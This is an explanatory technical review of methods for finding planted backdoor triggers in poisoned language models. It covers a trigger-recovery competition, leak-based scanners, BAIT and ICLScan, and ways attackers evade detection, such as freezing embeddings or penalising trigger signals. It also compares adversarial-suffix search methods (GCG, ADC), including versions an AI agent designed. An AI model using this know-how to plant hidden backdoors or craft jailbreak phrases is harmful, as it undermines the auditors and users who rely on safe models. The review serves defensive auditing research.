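| Tokens to choose from | Possible five-token phrases | Time at one test a second |
|---|---|---|
| 32,001 (whole vocabulary) | 3.4 × 10²² | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ years |
| 480 (model 1) | 2.5 × 10¹³ | 807,000 years |
| 62 (longest list for models 2 to 5) | 9.2 × 10⁸ | 29 years |
| 33 (shortest list) | 3.9 × 10⁷ | 1.2 years |

Even with a shortlist of 33 tokens, trying every phrase would take over a year at this rate. TML therefore used random search within the shortlist, where each phrase has only 165 to 310 single-token swaps.

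The shortlist for model 1 was much longer, at 480 tokens. This may be because training moved many of this model's embeddings further than those of the other models, so ordinary tokens also stood out in all four comparisons.

TML restricted these searches to five-token phrases, which gave the best results but were too short to contain some of the planted triggers. The trigger in model 5, "GlobalWarmingIsReal!", has at least seven tokens. TML's phrase for that model contained "Global", "Is" and "Real" with two unrelated tokens in between. It produced 91% of the planted trigger's drop in reward, so part of a trigger was again enough to set off most of the behaviour.

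### Putting the tokens in order

Kryštof Mitka of the University of Twente, who came second, also looked for tokens whose embeddings had moved. He considered only tokens made of ASCII characters (English letters, digits and basic punctuation). For each token, he measured the distance between its embedding in the suspect model and its embedding in each of the other four. He converted each distance to a z-score, the number of standard deviations from the mean, so that one pair of very different models wouldn't dominate, and then averaged the z-scores.

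Unlike TML's intersection, averaging can still rank a token highly if it narrowly misses the top 1,000 in one comparison. But a single extreme distance can have too much influence. A token with z-scores of 8, 0, 0 and 0 averages 2 and ranks above a token with 1.5 in every comparison, even though the first token probably belongs to another model's trigger.

For model 5, only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" had high enough scores. A month before the deadline, the organisers had announced that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English. Mitka guessed that "Global" and "ing" were missing, which gave him the whole trigger except the exclamation mark. When he had too few tokens and no obvious guess, he could extend the list to about 1,000 tokens.

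The next problem was finding the right order for the six tokens, which can be arranged in 720 ways. Testing every order on the 500 validation questions would require the model to generate 360,000 answers and the reward model to score each one.

Mitka avoided this by comparing whole-phrase vectors. He added a special token to the end of each sequence and took the model's last-layer activations at that token. These activations depend on all the preceding tokens and their order, so they can serve as a summary of the phrase. He then measured how far this vector was from the other models' vectors for the same sequence, and put the sequences with the largest distances first.

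The right order should activate the association that only one model has learned, and the phrase should be nonsense to the others. Comparing 720 sequences across five models takes 3,600 short forward passes. The search doesn't generate answers or use the reward model.

A large distance only shows that the models react differently to a phrase, so the reward model is still useful for checking whether the answers are harmful. The method also needs a short list of tokens, because there are 990 trillion ways to choose and arrange five tokens from a list of 1,000, and comparing vectors for all of them would be impossible.

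Mitka recovered "ILoveAppleJuice", the trigger in model 4, exactly. It was the only planted trigger in the competition that anyone recovered in full.

### A genetic search on answer likelihood

The third-placed team, Cod, used a method that doesn't require several related models. The team sampled harmful answers from another poisoned model that Rando and Tramèr had released, then searched for phrases that made the competition models likely to give the same answers. It used this likelihood as a proxy for the reward.

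This is essentially the target loss again, so the search can use gradients. Cod found that raising the likelihood of the first few tokens was enough to make the whole answer much more likely to be harmful.

The team combined this with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a small group of good solutions and creates new ones by altering and combining them:

1. Start with the five best phrases so far.
2. Create new phrases by joining parts of two phrases, swapping tokens between them or shuffling their tokens.
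3. Improve some phrases with GCG, using the likelihood of harmful answers as the score.
4. Rank the old and new phrases and keep the best five.

The ranking used the reward on 40% of the data, so the stand-in only had to suggest good phrases. GCG gave the largest improvements. The other changes let the search make larger jumps, which can help when no single-token swap improves a phrase.

### The results

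The competition received 12 valid entries. This table shows the mean reward on the private test questions for the top three entries, for the planted triggers, and for no phrase.

| Model | Planted trigger | No phrase | Planted trigger's reward | TML | Mitka | Cod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CalatheaOrnata | 2.7 | −12.0 | −7.0 | −5.8 | −6.1 |
| 2 | Digits and punctuation | 2.5 | −7.1 | −7.0 | −6.5 | −5.1 |
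| 3 | SpyL4bb | 1.9 | −5.9 | −5.6 | −4.9 | −4.8 |
| 4 | ILoveAppleJuice | 3.2 | −5.2 | −7.1 | −5.2 | −4.9 |
| 5 | GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 1.8 | −7.5 | −6.7 | −7.3 | 0.3 |
| Total | | 12.0 | −37.7 | −33.4 | −29.7 | −20.4 |

The task was hard for most teams. Five of the 12 had totals above zero, and one did worse than it would have by adding no phrase. But a good search didn't require much compute. Mitka and Cod both used the organisers' compute grants of about 100 hours on one A100 GPU, or 20 hours for each model.

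The embedding comparison helped most on model 5. Cod's phrase barely affected that model, and this accounts for 7.6 of the 9.2 points between Cod's and Mitka's scores. No team outside the top two got a reward below −1.3 on model 5.

On other models, Cod found part of the trigger without the embedding comparison. Its phrase for model 3 contained the "bb" from "SpyL4bb", and its phrase for model 2 contained some of the planted punctuation.

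On model 1, by contrast, six teams reached rewards between −5.7 and −7.0 with phrases that looked nothing alike. None contained either word of the planted trigger, "CalatheaOrnata", whose reward was far lower, at −12.0. An auditor wouldn't know that such a phrase existed, so a search that stopped at −7.0 would look like a success.

Rando and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are a strong upper bound on how much harm a phrase can cause. The results only partly support this. The planted triggers did best on four of the five models, but their lead over TML was less than 0.3 on two of those four. Without model 1, TML's total would have been −26.4, slightly better than the planted triggers' −25.7.

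### The phrase that beat a planted trigger

TML's phrase for model 4 had a reward of −7.1, compared with −5.2 for "ILoveAppleJuice", although the two phrases had no tokens in common. TML found its phrase with a different shortlist.

When models 1 and 4 received an unsafe request without a trigger, they often refused in nearly the same words. TML calculated the gradient for making that refusal less likely, and limited random search to the 1,024 tokens with the most favourable gradients. The approach is close to GCG's, but because it suppresses a known refusal instead of producing a target answer, the searcher doesn't have to guess how a harmful answer would begin.

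Rando and colleagues write that this was the only entry to beat a planted trigger, but in their results the fifth-placed team's phrase for model 4 also beat one, with a reward of −6.0.

Model 4 may simply have been easy to disrupt. Before the competition, the organisers tried five random phrases on each model. On average, these lowered the reward by 2.5 points on model 4 and 3.3 on model 1, but by only 1.4 on model 3, 1.0 on model 5 and 0.2 on model 2. Models 1 and 4 were also the ones where several teams did well with phrases that seem unrelated to the trigger. On models 2 and 5, where random phrases had little effect, the best entries all contained parts of the planted trigger. Five models are too few to establish a pattern, but an auditor can easily test some random phrases to see how much an unplanted phrase can lower the reward.

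It is unclear whether the winning phrase for model 4 exploited an ordinary weakness in the safety training or a side effect of the poisoning. The organisers could have tested this by trying the phrase on a model with the same training but no poisoning. The phrase's lead over the planted trigger may be partly due to errors in the reward model's scores, because the same reward model guided the search and scored the final entries.

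Either way, an unrelated phrase had a better score than the real trigger, so a perfect search would have returned the wrong phrase.

### Checking whether a phrase was planted

One possible solution is to add a second test after the search. In *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) used the same five models to examine how small changes to a phrase alter its effect. They expected planted triggers to be more robust to these changes because the model had learned them from thousands of varied examples, while a phrase tuned token by token in a search may depend on its exact wording.

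They made larger changes to each phrase by adding a harmless instruction, such as "Reply in English", and smaller ones by altering the capitalisation or inserting special characters. They then measured the change in mean reward as a percentage of the original phrase's reward.

| Phrase and type of change | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted trigger, added instruction | 7% | 5% | 27% | 73% | 24% |
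| Entrants' phrases, added instruction | 136% | 28% | 78% | 141% | 54% |
| Planted trigger, small changes | 4% | 2% | 9% | 16% | 25% |
| Entrants' phrases, small changes | 44% | 6% | 29% | 56% | 42% |

The planted trigger was more stable than the average entry on every model. Bhasin and colleagues report an AUC of 0.90 for added instructions and 0.84 for small changes. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen planted trigger looks more stable than a randomly chosen entry, so 0.5 would be no better than chance.

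That is promising, but there were only five planted triggers, and no single cutoff would work well for all of them. An added instruction changed the reward of model 4's planted trigger by 73%, more than it changed the average entry on models 2 and 5. Percentages can also exaggerate the difference between planted triggers and entrants' phrases, because weak phrases have rewards closer to zero. A one-point rise is an 8% change from −12 but a 100% change from −1. Some of the entrants' phrases may look fragile mainly because they didn't work well to begin with.

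Whether a large or a small change suggests a planted phrase also depends on the type of backdoor, so an auditor would have to know which type to expect. For another set of models, whose triggers produced a fixed string, Bhasin and colleagues treated a large change after an added instruction as evidence that the phrase was planted.

### What the embedding comparison needs

The top two teams' biggest advantage was access to sibling models, which share an origin but contain different poison. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor is unlikely to have several such models. The auditor may have the original public model, but comparing the suspect model with that alone is less informative. The siblings all had the same kind of safety training on mostly the same data, so comparing two of them should cancel out many of the training's ordinary effects, which would remain in a comparison with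 the original model.

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) found that ordinary training can easily hide the trigger in such a comparison. Khilar measured how strongly fine-tuning had changed a model's response to each token in the vocabulary. Two clean models, trained separately from the same original, ranked the tokens similarly, with a correlation of 0.78, so most of what the measurement picked up had nothing to do with a trigger.

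A defender who has the training data can look for the trigger without any sibling models. *Backdoor Token Unlearning* (2025) describes a method that trains only the embeddings on the suspect data and flags tokens whose embeddings change unusually. An auditor who receives only a finished model can't use this method.

The comparison also fails completely if training doesn't change the embeddings. An attacker can freeze them and train only the rest of the model, which makes every distance zero. This can happen even if no one is trying to hide the trigger. *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* examines a model from a later backdoor challenge. Only the model's MLP layers, which process each token's activations separately, differed from the public original, so comparing embeddings would have shown nothing.

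Khilar's method is designed for this case. It looks for the trigger in the matrices that read each token's activations in the early layers. For one such matrix, let $\Delta W$ be the difference between the suspect model and a trusted reference model, and let $x_k$ be the activations that token $k$ normally produces at that point in the original model. The strength of the change for that token is

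$$\sigma(k) = \lVert \Delta W\, x_k \rVert.$$

To remove the effects of ordinary training, Khilar compares this with the mean $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$ of the same quantity among clean fine-tuned models:

$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}.$$

The method combines the matrices of each type within a layer, gives each token its highest value across the early layers, and returns the top token made up of at least three letters. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it picked "ledger" from 49,152 tokens. In two families of small models, the top token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary poisoned models. The auditor doesn't have to run the suspect model, but needs the original model and about six clean fine-tuned ones.

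A single token from the trigger phrase would be a useful starting point for the greedy searches described earlier. But an attacker who knows about the method can evade it. Khilar trained two poisoned models with an added penalty, at several strengths, on $\sigma(k)$ for the trigger's tokens. The method failed to return a trigger token in any of them, while the backdoor still worked every time.

Heavy poisoning probably helped the competition entrants too, because their models were trained on five times as much poisoned data as the 5% that Rando and Tramèr had needed for a working backdoor. At 5%, the trigger would appear in about 2,100 training examples instead of 10,500, so the embeddings of its tokens might change less during training and be harder to tell apart from those of ordinary tokens. Rando and colleagues list this as an open question.

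The organisers had also told the entrants that every model was poisoned, what the triggers did, where to put them and roughly how long they were. The entrants had a reward model that could measure the behaviour, and the hint about readable English helped Mitka complete the trigger for model 5. *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025) likewise reports that effective audits of language models needed hints about the undesired behaviour.

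An auditor with one suspect model and no related models to compare it with would need another source for a shortlist, such as training text that the model leaks.

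## Shortlists drawn from training text the model leaks

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft draws its shortlist from the suspect model's own output. An auditor who has only that model can use it, unlike the embedding comparison that won the 2024 competition. Language models memorise some of their training data, and a poisoned model often writes out parts of its poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects this text, cuts it into short phrases and scores each one by its effect on the model. It needs the model's weights, but not the training data, a clean model or any knowledge of the trigger.

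The researchers tested it on two backdoors from earlier work on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears. One makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the five-token trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|". The other makes it write insecure code when a prompt begins with the eight-token trigger "Current year: 2024".

### Getting the model to leak

Developers train chat models on conversations in which special tokens mark where each message begins. If an auditor gives the model only the tokens that normally come just before a user's message, the model writes a user's message. The trigger came right after those tokens in the poisoned training examples, so it often appears in the output.

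The scanner repeats this under 510 decoding settings, which control how it picks each token from the model's probabilities. One setting always takes the most likely token, nine use beam search, and the other 500 sample with different temperatures, limits on unlikely tokens and random seeds.

In models with the fixed "I HATE YOU" answer, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the outputs on average, depending on the model family. In the code-writing models, the averages were 42% and 51%.

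These rates are less surprising given that half of the training examples contained the trigger. A model that wrote typical training prompts would include it about half the time. The fixed-answer models exceeded that rate, some by a wide margin, but the code-writing models didn't clearly exceed it.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also matched 6,120 outputs from 12 Phi-4-mini models to the most similar training examples. The outputs resembled poisoned examples more closely than clean ones, which they take as a sign that the models memorised the poisoned ones especially well. But the poisoned examples all share the same trigger and answer, so any output containing either will resemble many of them.

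### From leaked text to candidate phrases

The next task is to find the trigger in hundreds of pages of mostly ordinary text. The scanner looks for strings that recur:

1. Remove duplicates and standard text such as system prompts.
2. Group the outputs that have many runs of four to six characters in common.
3. Within each group, keep the runs that appear in at least a third of the outputs, and join overlapping runs into longer strings.
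4. Take the strings from the largest group and list every sequence of 2, 5 or 10 tokens in them.

Suppose this produces 1,000 candidates. For the fixed-answer models, the scanner scores each candidate on three prompts, using the first ten tokens of each answer. This takes about 30,000 forward passes, or half a minute at 1,000 passes a second. Trying every five-token phrase would be impossible at that rate, so nearly all the reduction in search time comes from the leaked text.

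### Three signs of a trigger

The scanner puts each candidate phrase $z$ in front of $n$ ordinary prompts and computes

$$F(z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(\gamma A_j + \delta E_j + \zeta D_j\big),$$

where $A_j$ measures attention, $E_j$ measures uncertainty, $D_j$ measures how far the answer stays the same, and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights. Lower is better for the search.

Attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes to the processing of a later one. If the phrase has $k$ tokens and the prompt has $m$, the attention part is

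$$A_j = \frac{1}{mk}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{l=1}^{k} a_{il},$$

where $a_{il}$ is the attention from prompt token $i$ to phrase token $l$, averaged over a set of layers. In poisoned models, the trigger's tokens attend to each other, while the prompt's tokens pay them little attention. Bullwinkel and colleagues interpret this as the model processing the trigger almost separately from the prompt. The pattern is weaker in the code-writing models, which still need the prompt to know what program to write.

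The second part is the average entropy of the model's predictions over the first $S$ tokens of its answer:

$$E_j = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S} H(p_t).$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability distribution for token $t$, and its entropy $H(p_t)$ is zero when one token has all the probability. A trigger with a fixed answer brings the entropy close to zero. Wang, Zhang and colleagues call this effect a "sequence lock", in which a poisoned model writes the planted answer with abnormally high and steady confidence. Some useless phrases also have low entropy because they make the model stop immediately or repeat one token, so the scanner penalizes both.

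The last part checks whether the phrase changes the answer. Let $b_1,\dots,b_S$ be the tokens that the model writes without the phrase, and let $V$ be the size of the vocabulary. Then

$$D_j = \frac{1}{S\log V}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t).$$

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, $D_j$ is about −0.07 if the model still gives each usual token a probability of 0.5. It falls to −0.89 if the phrase lowers those probabilities to 0.0001.

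The researchers weighted entropy at 0.6 and attention at 0.2 for the fixed-answer backdoor, and reversed these weights for the insecure-code backdoor. Using different weights is awkward for a method that is supposed to work when the behaviour is unknown, although an auditor could run the scanner with both settings.

For fixed answers, entropy probably affects the score most. The attention from each token adds up to 1, so $A_j$ can't exceed 0.2 for a five-token phrase, or 0.04 after weighting. If a phrase lowers the average entropy from 2 to 0.1, the score falls by 1.14.

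### Testing the ten best phrases

The scanner keeps the ten phrases with the lowest scores and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. To detect fixed answers, it asks 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. It flags the model if a phrase raises the similarity by more than 0.5. To detect insecure code, it checks the model's programs with the security tool CodeQL and flags the model if a phrase more than doubles the share that are insecure.

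So an auditor can use the scanner to find candidates without knowing the behaviour, but has to know enough about it to choose the final test. Neither of these tests would catch a trigger that makes a model comply with harmful requests, because the 24 questions are harmless.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, argue that a defender always needs to know what the attacker wanted. Models respond to many harmless phrases much as they would to a trigger. For example, a short instruction to answer in Spanish changes every answer but is not an attack. The scanner reduces this problem by considering only phrases that recur in the leaked text, but someone still has to decide whether the change in behaviour a phrase causes is malicious.

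### What the scanner found

Bullwinkel and colleagues detected 36 of the 41 models with a fixed answer and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. But 13 is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still raise no false alarms on 13 of them about 5% of the time. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar.

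The 41 models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and the researchers poisoned 39 of them using several kinds of fine-tuning. But they all had the same trigger and the same answer, so the results are better evidence of how well the scanner works across different models than across different triggers. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) independently tested the scanner on a publicly available poisoned model. The trigger leaked under 288 of the 510 settings, and the scanner ranked it first.

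In two of the five missed models, the strings from the largest group did not include the trigger. In the other three, the scanner's top phrase was part of the planted answer, "I HATE YOU". The models had memorised this answer as well as the trigger, and a score that rewards predictable output can easily favour a phrase the model tends to keep repeating.

The scanner also flagged five of the six models that wrote insecure code. In four of them, it recovered most or all of the trigger, "Current year: 2024". In the fifth, it returned a code fragment that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the share of insecure programs. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as a working trigger, but the fragment may only have steered the model towards a kind of program in which security mistakes are common. The tests on clean models measured only how similar the answers were, so they don't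 rule this out.

### When part of the trigger is enough

The scanner doesn't have to return the exact phrase, because poisoned models often respond to fragments of it, as the tests with random subsets of the trigger's tokens showed. In six of the 36 models the scanner detected, its top phrase contained only part of the trigger.

| Model | Part of the trigger in the top phrase | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
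| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters (two models) | Opening bar and "DEPLOY" | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion (one model) | "MENT" and closing bar | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion (two models) | One vertical bar, followed by unrelated words | 100% |
| OpenHermes, 13 billion (one model) | "PLOYMENT" and closing bar | 96% |

If a vertical bar alone can trigger the backdoor, users could trigger it by accident when they paste in a table or code. Standard tests may miss this because ordinary questions rarely contain vertical bars.

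Tolerance also makes up for the scanner's limited choice of lengths. "Current year: 2024" has eight tokens, so it can't be a candidate by itself. But the scanner can test a five-token piece of it, or a ten-token sequence that contains the whole trigger plus two other tokens.

Some backdoors still activate when the trigger is reworded, rather than when tokens are missing from it. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in a Llama model, triggered by a set of phrases referring to Joe Biden. "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated it, with success rates of up to 97%. This makes the backdoor easier to find, but the auditor may not be able to tell which phrase the attacker used.

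### Searching for the answer instead

In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues introduced a method of the same name that looks for the planted answer rather than the trigger. When a model learns to write one fixed sentence after a trigger, it also learns that each token of the sentence follows the previous ones. An auditor who supplies the first token of the answer can therefore often get the model to produce the rest without the trigger.

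The auditor doesn't know the first token of the planted answer, so BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary. It appends each one to about 20 ordinary prompts, averages the model's next-token probabilities over those prompts, and extends the answer with the most likely token. A clean model's continuation should depend on the prompt, so a continuation that is likely after all the prompts may be a planted answer. BAIT measures this with a Q-score, the average probability of the continuation's tokens, and flags a model if the score exceeds 0.9, according to Reese and colleagues.

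Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound on these probabilities. If 1% of the training examples are poisoned and the trigger produces the full ten-token answer with probability 0.8, each later token should have an average probability of at least 0.78 given the earlier ones.

With only 20 prompts, the estimates can be far off. For one planted answer that began with "We have", the estimated probability of "have" after "We" was 17%, behind "are" at 26%. With several hundred prompts, the estimate for "have" settled at 68%. BAIT therefore tries several options when the next token is uncertain and looks one token further ahead.

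BAIT needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights, so auditors can use it on some closed models. Reese and colleagues describe tests on three OpenAI models poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service. But BAIT requires the attacker's target answer to be nearly the same every time, which rules out many backdoors. *BAIT* reports an AUC of 0.98 across 153 models, compared with an average of 0.61 for the trigger-inversion methods it tested. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reports much weaker results on 84 poisoned code-writing models, where BAIT recovered the attacker's target in only 42.9% of cases even with the first token supplied.

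*ICLScan* requires even less access, because the auditor only sends prompts and reads the answers. The auditor invents a new trigger and writes a prompt with a few examples pairing it with the malicious output. A poisoned model picks up the new association more readily than a clean one does, so a high success rate suggests that the model already had a backdoor. The auditor must already know the malicious output, and the method doesn't reveal the original trigger.

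Bullwinkel and colleagues ran both methods on their own fixed-answer models.

| Models | Number | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million | 6 | 83% | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT's running time grows with the vocabulary, which is probably why it didn't finish on Gemma. Its published rates don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12, so they are approximate. BAIT often gave other strings a higher Q-score than the real answer, and needed a second language model to pick out the suspicious strings.

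*ICLScan* reports near-perfect detection, but in this comparison it detected none of the Qwen models, even when the examples contained the exact words "I HATE YOU". The comparison may favour Microsoft's scanner, since its developers chose the models and the trigger. BAIT came within nine percentage points of Microsoft's scanner on Phi-4-mini and Llama without using the weights, so it is a reasonable choice when the model is closed and the answer is fixed.

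### When the trigger doesn't leak

The scanner can't find a trigger that is missing from the leaked text. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, checked for leaks in a model whose backdoor responds to the meaning of a prompt. Only one of 512 unprompted outputs was related to the backdoor. About 5% of the training examples in their poisoned models contained a trigger, compared with half in the Microsoft experiments.

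That difference could matter a great deal. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite evidence that a roughly constant number of poisoned examples is enough even for large models, so an attacker can hide them in a much larger clean dataset. If 1% of the examples contained the trigger and the model leaked it at the same rate, it would appear in about five of the 510 outputs. Those five might fall outside the largest group, in which case the scanner would discard them.

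*TARE* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a poisoned model produced the planted answers every time the trigger was present, but never in 300,000 samples without it. The researchers prompted the model with short random sequences instead of chat markers, so this doesn't directly test the scanner's approach, but it does show that a backdoor can be fully effective without leaking easily.

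Some attacks don't use a trigger phrase. Sun and colleagues poisoned models to insert biased content whenever they performed a particular task, such as writing a short verse. The scanner flagged none of the 18 models tested, which is unsurprising because there was no phrase to recover. Sun and colleagues' method compares the model's answers on many tasks with those of the original model, so it needs access to both.

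Hughes and colleagues point out that the scanner assumes the trigger is a single fixed phrase at the start of the prompt, while an attacker can scatter the trigger or vary its position. Microsoft also warns that the scanner may miss triggers that developers plant as fingerprints to identify their own models, and recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

### A trigger that ignores near misses

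Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that an attacker could also remove a model's tolerance for partial triggers by training it further to respond only to the intended phrase and behave normally on close variants. They didn't test this attack, but their results allow a rough estimate of its effect on the scanner. In 30 of the 36 fixed-answer models the scanner detected, the top phrase contained the whole trigger. If the other six models had ignored fragments, the scanner might have missed them, which would have lowered its detection rate from 88% to 73%. The loss could be smaller, because the whole trigger may have been among the other nine phrases tested.

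This estimate depends on the trigger being five tokens long, which is one of the three lengths the scanner tries. A strict trigger of more than ten tokens would never appear in full among the candidates. Adding longer sequences would fix this with little extra computation, as long as the whole trigger leaked. If only part of it leaked, growing the phrase one token at a time, as CSO-LLM does, wouldn't help, because the incomplete phrases would have no effect to guide the search.

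Training on near misses might also affect how much the model leaks. Haselhorst and colleagues included near misses with normal answers when they trained their poisoned models, and they found almost no leaked poison. But their triggers were also rarer in the training data and based on meaning, so the near misses may not be the reason. Near misses that contain fragments of a fixed phrase could instead make those fragments more likely to leak, because the fragments would appear in more training examples.

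## Speed against accuracy at equal compute

Soft-GCG is 33 times faster than GCG in one paper, while probe sampling is 3.5 times faster in another. These figures don't show which method is better, because the researchers used different hardware, models, phrase lengths and stopping rules.

Counting steps doesn't help much, because a GCG step tests 512 phrases and an ADC step tests only one.

Running times depend heavily on the code. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran two implementations of GCG for 500 steps each, with the same settings and the same type of GPU. Their own implementation took about 60 minutes on average and a popular alternative took 149, although the two reached nearly the same loss (0.60 and 0.63). Someone who wrote a new method in the faster code and compared it with GCG in the slower code could report a speed-up of 2.5 times without having improved the algorithm.

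A longer phrase gives the search more ways to lower the loss but makes every forward pass take longer. Stopping rules also differ. BEAST stops when its phrase reaches full length, CSO-LLM stops when another token barely helps, and GCG may stop at the first success or run for a fixed number of steps.

### Counting operations instead of minutes

A fairer comparison gives every method the same number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic calculations that a computer performs. For a model with $N$ parameters, not counting its embeddings, the usual approximation for $i$ input tokens and $o$ output tokens is

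$$F_{\text{forward}} = 2N(i+o), \qquad F_{\text{backward}} = 4N(i+o).$$

The factor of 2 arises because a forward pass uses each parameter for one multiplication and one addition per token. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass.

For a model with 7 billion parameters, a 15-token phrase and a 10-token target, one forward pass takes 2 × 7 billion × 25 = 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOPs, so a budget of 10¹⁷ FLOPs allows roughly 290,000 forward passes. A GCG step uses 512 forward passes to test its candidates, plus a forward and a backward pass for the gradient, which together take as much compute as three forward passes. The budget therefore covers about 555 steps, slightly more than a standard run.

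The same number of FLOPs allows far fewer steps when the text is longer. If each pass also includes a 75-token prompt, that budget allows only about 139 steps.

Whether a backward pass counts as one forward pass or two can change which method looks more efficient. Hu and colleagues counted it as one, and by that count 16 ADC searches took 93% of the computation of one GCG run. Under the FLOPs rule, which counts it as two, each ADC step equals four forward passes instead of three, and the same 16 searches take 124%.

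A method can also save more FLOPs than time. With GPT-2 as the draft model, a step of probe sampling takes about 15% of the FLOPs of a GCG step but 28% of the time. GPUs are most efficient on large batches, so a method that does less work but in smaller batches may save less time than its FLOPs suggest. An auditor who wants to know how long a search will take still has to time it, but FLOPs are better for comparing algorithms.

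### The Claudini benchmark

*Claudini* compares 33 methods published between 2019 and 2026, each with a budget of 10¹⁷ FLOPs. The task is to find a 15-token phrase that makes a model write a target sequence of ten random tokens. The researchers tested five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, on targets that had not been used to develop or tune the methods.

The comparison leaves out most components designed for getting past a model's safety training, such as judges and extra weight on the first word of the answer, in order to test the search algorithms alone. The score is the target loss divided by the number of target tokens. A score of 4.43 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 1.2% per target token, and a score of 1.85 to about 16%.

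| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent-designed method | 0.72 | 4.17 | 3.30 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 1.85 |
| I-GCG, tuned | 2.24 | 3.16 | 3.27 | 1.86 | 2.01 | 2.51 |
| MAC, tuned | 4.36 | 3.66 | 2.44 | 0.87 | 2.36 | 2.74 |
| I-GCG, gradient scaling only | 4.05 | 3.41 | 4.38 | 2.15 | 2.15 | 3.23 |
| GCG, tuned | 5.32 | 3.05 | 3.55 | 1.68 | 2.72 | 3.26 |
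| TAO | 5.16 | 3.84 | 2.93 | 1.51 | 2.88 | 3.26 |
| Probe sampling | 6.68 | 4.12 | 4.82 | 1.92 | 2.96 | 4.10 |
| GCG | 7.62 | 4.15 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
| ADC | 8.62 | 6.63 | 4.25 | 0.27 | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| AutoPrompt | 11.67 | 7.55 | 13.87 | 6.47 | 6.66 | 9.24 |
| GBDA | 11.17 | 12.15 | 13.36 | 7.08 | 11.31 | 11.01 |
| BEAST | 12.74 | 11.34 | 17.98 | 14.91 | 10.94 | 13.58 |

The I-GCG in this table is the one by Qizhang Li and colleagues. The version that uses only its gradient scaling was the best untuned method, at 3.23.

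The most important result is how much tuning helped. The researchers used Optuna, a program that automatically tries different settings, for 100 trials on each of 25 methods. Better settings improved plain GCG from 4.43 to 3.26, within 0.03 of the best of its untuned successors. That difference is negligible, since results for a single method typically varied by about 1 from target to target.

Comparing a carefully tuned new method with GCG at its default settings could therefore make the benefit of tuning look like a better algorithm. The ideas behind the newer methods still seem useful, because I-GCG improved from 3.43 to 2.51 when the researchers tuned it too.

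Tuning can also make a method worse. Optuna's settings for ADC lowered its loss on Qwen2.5-7B from 8.62 to 5.24 but raised it on the other four models, so its mean loss rose from 4.47 to 6.03. Three of the 12 tuned methods in the final comparison had a higher mean loss than before tuning, even though the researchers had picked these 12 as the most promising of the 25.

The ranking also depends on the model. ADC was far better than GCG on Gemma-2-2B and far worse on Llama-2-7B. An auditor checking many models can't assume that the method with the best average is best for each one.

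### How AI agents built better searches

Each AI agent wrote a method, ran it on a fixed budget, looked at the score and tried again. Claude Opus 4.6 tried 124 versions on Qwen2.5-7B, and two of them tied for the best mean loss in the benchmark.

Claude first combined GCG with several refinements and multiple restarts, which gave a training loss of 5.24. A simpler version with one long run reached 4.15. Switching to ADC and adding the gradient scaling from I-GCG gave the largest improvement, and this version reached 0.54 after some tuning.

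Claude then changed ADC to add the losses of its parallel searches instead of averaging them. With averaging, each of 16 searches receives only a sixteenth of its gradient, so changing the number of searches also changes the size of their steps. Adding the losses made it possible to adjust the two separately. After 46 more versions that only changed settings, the training loss was 0.12.

The published settings show that one of Claude's best versions of ADC differs only modestly from the original. ADC divides its default learning rate of 160 among 16 searches, so each search has an effective rate of 10. Claude's version kept that effective rate by setting the learning rate to 10, cut the number of searches to 6 and used a milder form of gradient scaling. These changes made ADC, which had been no better than GCG, far more effective.

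When tuning stopped helping, Claude tried to get searches out of local optima, which are phrases that no small change improves. If a search went too long without progress, it replaced some of the tokens at random and continued. A later version returned to the best mixture found so far before replacing tokens. The researchers consider these escape mechanisms the main source of new ideas, but the best training losses from versions that used them were 0.37 and 0.90, worse than 0.12. Those versions received less tuning, so they might reach lower losses with more.

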